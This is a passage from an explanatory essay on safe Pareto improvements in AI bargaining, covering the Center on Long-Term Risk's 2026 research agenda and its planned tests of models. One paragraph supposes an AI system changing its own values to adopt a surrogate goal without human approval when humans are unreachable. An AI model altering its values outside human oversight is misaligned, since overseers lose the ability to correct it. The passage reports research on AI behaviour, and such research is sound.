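None of these methods requires A and B to agree on who deserves the disputed 20 units. But the methods are meant to improve on how the agents would have bargained by default. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement of a seminar by Sauerberg, notes that players may not know or agree on what that default is, and that posturing may keep them from revealing their true beliefs.

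Suppose A's firm says that A would have blocked, while B's firm suspects that A would have accepted an equal split. The proposal (25, 25) gives each agent 5 units more than a blockade would, but 25 units less than an equal split would. The two firms could therefore disagree about whether the proposal is an improvement, just as they disagree about whether a demand is extortion.

Disagreement about the default is easier to resolve than disagreement about fairness. The default is what the agents would have done, and they may be able to show that with code. They also don't have to predict whether their defaults would lead to a blockade, because a renegotiation program replaces the blockade only if one actually results.

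But code doesn't show why a firm chose its default. Oesterheld has also raised a broader worry, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda calls the justification gap. Even if a change improves on certain default strategies, the players might do better still with a strategy that is neither the default nor the improved version. Renegotiation programs partly address this because they can improve on any default a player chooses, but they don't determine which default the player should choose.

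A and B must also choose the fallback, and their separate ideas of fairness can help them do so. If each accepts only fallbacks that don't reward the other's demand, the best one is (50, 30), the same result as Armstrong's rule for graded refusal. But it is also the fallback that gives calculating agents the strongest reason to hold out.

I expect that making failed bargaining less harmful works best when the agents' demands are fixed and visible before anyone agrees to do it. A small reduction in harm may be better than a large one if it changes fewer decisions about whether to hold out.

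### The 2026 agenda and its tests of AI models

DiGiovanni's agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, starts from the view that advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements without special help. Its concern is that people or early AI systems will rule out these improvements by mistake. B's firm could do this by making B block A's jobs after every refusal, without exception.

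A sensible safety rule could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid the system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems killed all humans, the system could no longer get that approval. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when contact with humans is impossible. He thinks this would add little risk, though developers would need to be confident that the system could not misuse the exception.

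The agenda has three parts. The first is to study the conditions under which agents would choose these improvements and to prepare advice for AI companies. The second is to build benchmarks and working methods so that AI systems can help with the research. The third is to test current models for behaviour and reasoning that could rule the improvements out.

The planned tests look for several kinds of failure:

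- A model recommends an irreversible commitment that would prevent a safe Pareto improvement, or agrees to make one when a user asks.
- It fails to suggest such an improvement where one would clearly help.
- It misunderstands the idea even after reading an explanation, or rejects it because of a mistake about the other side's incentives.
- It is overconfident about questions that experts still dispute.
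- It commits itself in a high-stakes case without using the time and tools it has to look for alternatives.

DiGiovanni plans to start with conversations and then move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents. He also wants to find out whether simple measures help, such as giving a model reading material on the subject. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes the workflow and his rough criteria for an unambiguous failure.

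Public results are still limited. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on early tests of whether models will make commitments that unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements, but gives no failure rates. The agenda includes only an informal observation that current models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even when given substantial background material.

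DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and he is unsure how much current models can reveal about future ones. He warns that training models to avoid these failures could backfire, for example by making them put off commitments that would have supported an improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk says a shortage of researchers is holding the work back, and it scheduled a four-week online course for August 2026 to train more.
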